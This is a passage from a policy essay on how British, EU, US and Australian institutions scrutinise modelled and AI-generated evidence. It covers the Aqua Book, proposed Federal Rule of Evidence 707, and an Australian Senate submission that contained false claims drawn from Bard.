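A modelling failure prompted the guidance that British officials use. In 2012, the government cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding serious errors in the Department for Transport's financial model. It then reviewed models across departments, and in 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guide to producing sound analysis.

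The Aqua Book divides responsibility for a piece of analysis among three roles. The commissioner, who needs the answer, has to state the question and how much depends on it. The analyst does the work, and an assurer who took no part in it checks whether it is good enough for its intended use. The checks should be proportionate to the risk. The analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, uncertainty-managed and robust (RIGOUR).

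If a British department bought the leaf blower survey, the assurer would have very little to check, because a vendor's brochure would not show that the survey was repeatable or grounded in reality. The department would have to run its own tests or tell ministers that it had not been able to. The Aqua Book is only guidance, so nobody could overturn the noise limit just because the department ignored the guidance. But under its split between roles, someone other than the buyer has to sign off the figure before a minister sees it, which addresses a problem that American rules leave to litigation.

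In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that NICE, the body that advises on which drugs the National Health Service should pay for, had treated the drug manufacturer Eisai unfairly. NICE had recommended restricting Eisai's drug for Alzheimer's disease, partly on the basis of a cost model, and gave the company a copy that it could read but not run, so Eisai could not test what happened when it changed the assumptions. This ruling goes further than the American cases above. In the trucking case, the advocacy group Public Citizen had complained that the agency disclosed its method too late for anyone to comment. Eisai had seen the model in time, and won the right to experiment with it. A department that relied on a simulation it couldn't share would risk a court finding unfair any consultation in which the simulation mattered.

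The European Commission writes an impact assessment for most of its important proposals. Its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines require an annex that describes the analytical methods, including any models, with their main assumptions and limits. Another annex reports who took part in the public consultation and what they said, which leaves no place to list simulated people as participants. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes members from outside the Commission, reviews the draft, and a proposal normally needs the board's approval to go ahead.

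The board sees the assessment before anyone votes on the proposal, so it could reject the $40 figure without waiting for a lawsuit. But the Commission can skip the assessment when it considers a proposal urgent. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals this way.

### Rule 707 and the courtroom

At trial, by contrast, a judge can keep weak evidence from the jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. If an economist relies on a synthetic survey to testify that travellers prefer one brand, the judge can already exclude the testimony under this rule. But Rule 702 covers only expert testimony. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely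 stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by holding AI output offered without an expert to the same standard as expert testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the drafting committee, sets out the latest version. The side offering the output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

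The committee's draft notes suggest what a judge should look at, and most of it applies to a synthetic survey:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it.

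Under the notes, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but the side offering it can overcome the problem by showing how developers trained the system and that tests found a low error rate. This is a sensible answer to the question that the rulings on agency models leave open. A tested error rate would count for more than an explanation of the internals, and a vendor with good test results can provide them without revealing its code.

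The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and Furman describes the comments as mixed. Most commenters thought the original wording, "machine-generated", covered too much. A few saw no problem to solve yet. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to the witness's statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence without experts was already a problem, especially in criminal cases.

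On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the draft but chose to consult technology experts before deciding whether to publish it for another round of comment. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives 15 October as the date of the next meeting. The October plan included a symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil court rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The outlook has since worsened, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster, and its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules in November,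 according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

If Rule 707 took effect, it would not apply to EPA rulemaking or committee hearings, which have no jury to protect and allow almost anything into the record. An agency's critics have to challenge a bad figure after it has entered the record. A clerk can still use the four questions in the rule's committee notes, since they were written for people who have to judge a system they did not build.

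### Legislatures

American courts rarely ask what evidence a legislature had when it passed a law. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature may base most economic and social laws on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If Congress set the leaf blower limit itself, it could rely on the $40 figure, a worse one, or none at all.

Courts demand strong evidence from legislatures mostly when a law restricts constitutional rights. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had cited psychological studies, but the Court found that they showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression, not causation. A state that relied on a synthetic survey to restrict speech would probably lose too. Courts would rarely apply such a demanding test to a rent cap, and they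 would not apply it to the Senate staff's projection of 97 million lost jobs, because the projection was not a law.

Legislatures also set rules for their own witnesses. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and foreign government payments connected with the hearing, but not how they arrived at their numbers. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime, but only if the witness does it knowingly. A lobbyist who repeats the vendor's 62% and sincerely believes it does not commit that crime.

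In 2023, a group of accounting academics sincerely but mistakenly made false claims in a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry into the consulting industry. The submission criticised the four largest firms, and James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, had used Google's chatbot Bard to research part of it. It falsely said that KPMG had been complicit in a wage theft scandal at the 7-Eleven chain and that several partners had resigned as a result. It also accused KPMG of auditing the Commonwealth Bank during another scandal, although KPMG had never audited the bank. It claimed that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audit work, but Deloitte had never audited Probuild.

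The firms complained to the Senate. They had few other options, because parliamentary privilege protects what people tell an inquiry, so the firms couldn't sue for defamation. Guthrie took responsibility, saying he had used Bard in his research for the first time, and the academics apologised and withdrew the false claims.

The errors came to light because they were about real companies that could recognize them as false. KPMG, for example, knew which banks it had audited. If the academics had submitted a simulated poll in which 71% of Australians distrusted consultants, no member of the public could have exposed it by saying they hadn't been polled. A committee that waits for complaints will therefore catch invented facts about companies much more often than invented public opinion.

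The Senate already had a rule that might have applied, a 1988 resolution that bars witnesses from giving evidence they don't believe "on reasonable grounds" to be substantially true. A committee could decide that an unchecked chatbot answer, or a simulated poll whose maker has published no test results, does not provide reasonable grounds. Under that reading, the rule would cover careless witnesses as well as liars, while the American crime covers only liars.

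Binding rules specifically on AI in evidence to legislative committees are hard to find, and no legislature appears to require witnesses to disclose that a figure came from simulated people. Parliaments have so far concentrated on their own use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which most of the world's national parliaments belong to, published guidelines in December 2024 that deal mainly with how members of parliament and staff should choose, govern and supervise AI tools. These would help a committee whose own researchers wanted to run a simulation more than one that received a simulation from a lobby group.

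A committee doesn't need to wait for its parliament, because it usually decides for itself what to ask for in a call for evidence and which submissions to publish. The chair of the committee considering the rent cap could add this to the next call:

> If your submission gives a figure for what people think, do or have experienced, state how many people answered. If AI produced any part of the figure, name the company and the model, and give the model's average error on questions with known answers. Tell us which other parts of the submission AI drafted or researched, and who checked them. The committee may decline to publish a submission that leaves this out.

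The advocacy group would have to answer "none" to the first question. The third question would have caught the Australian academics, because someone would have had to confirm, by name, that they had checked the claim about the Commonwealth Bank.
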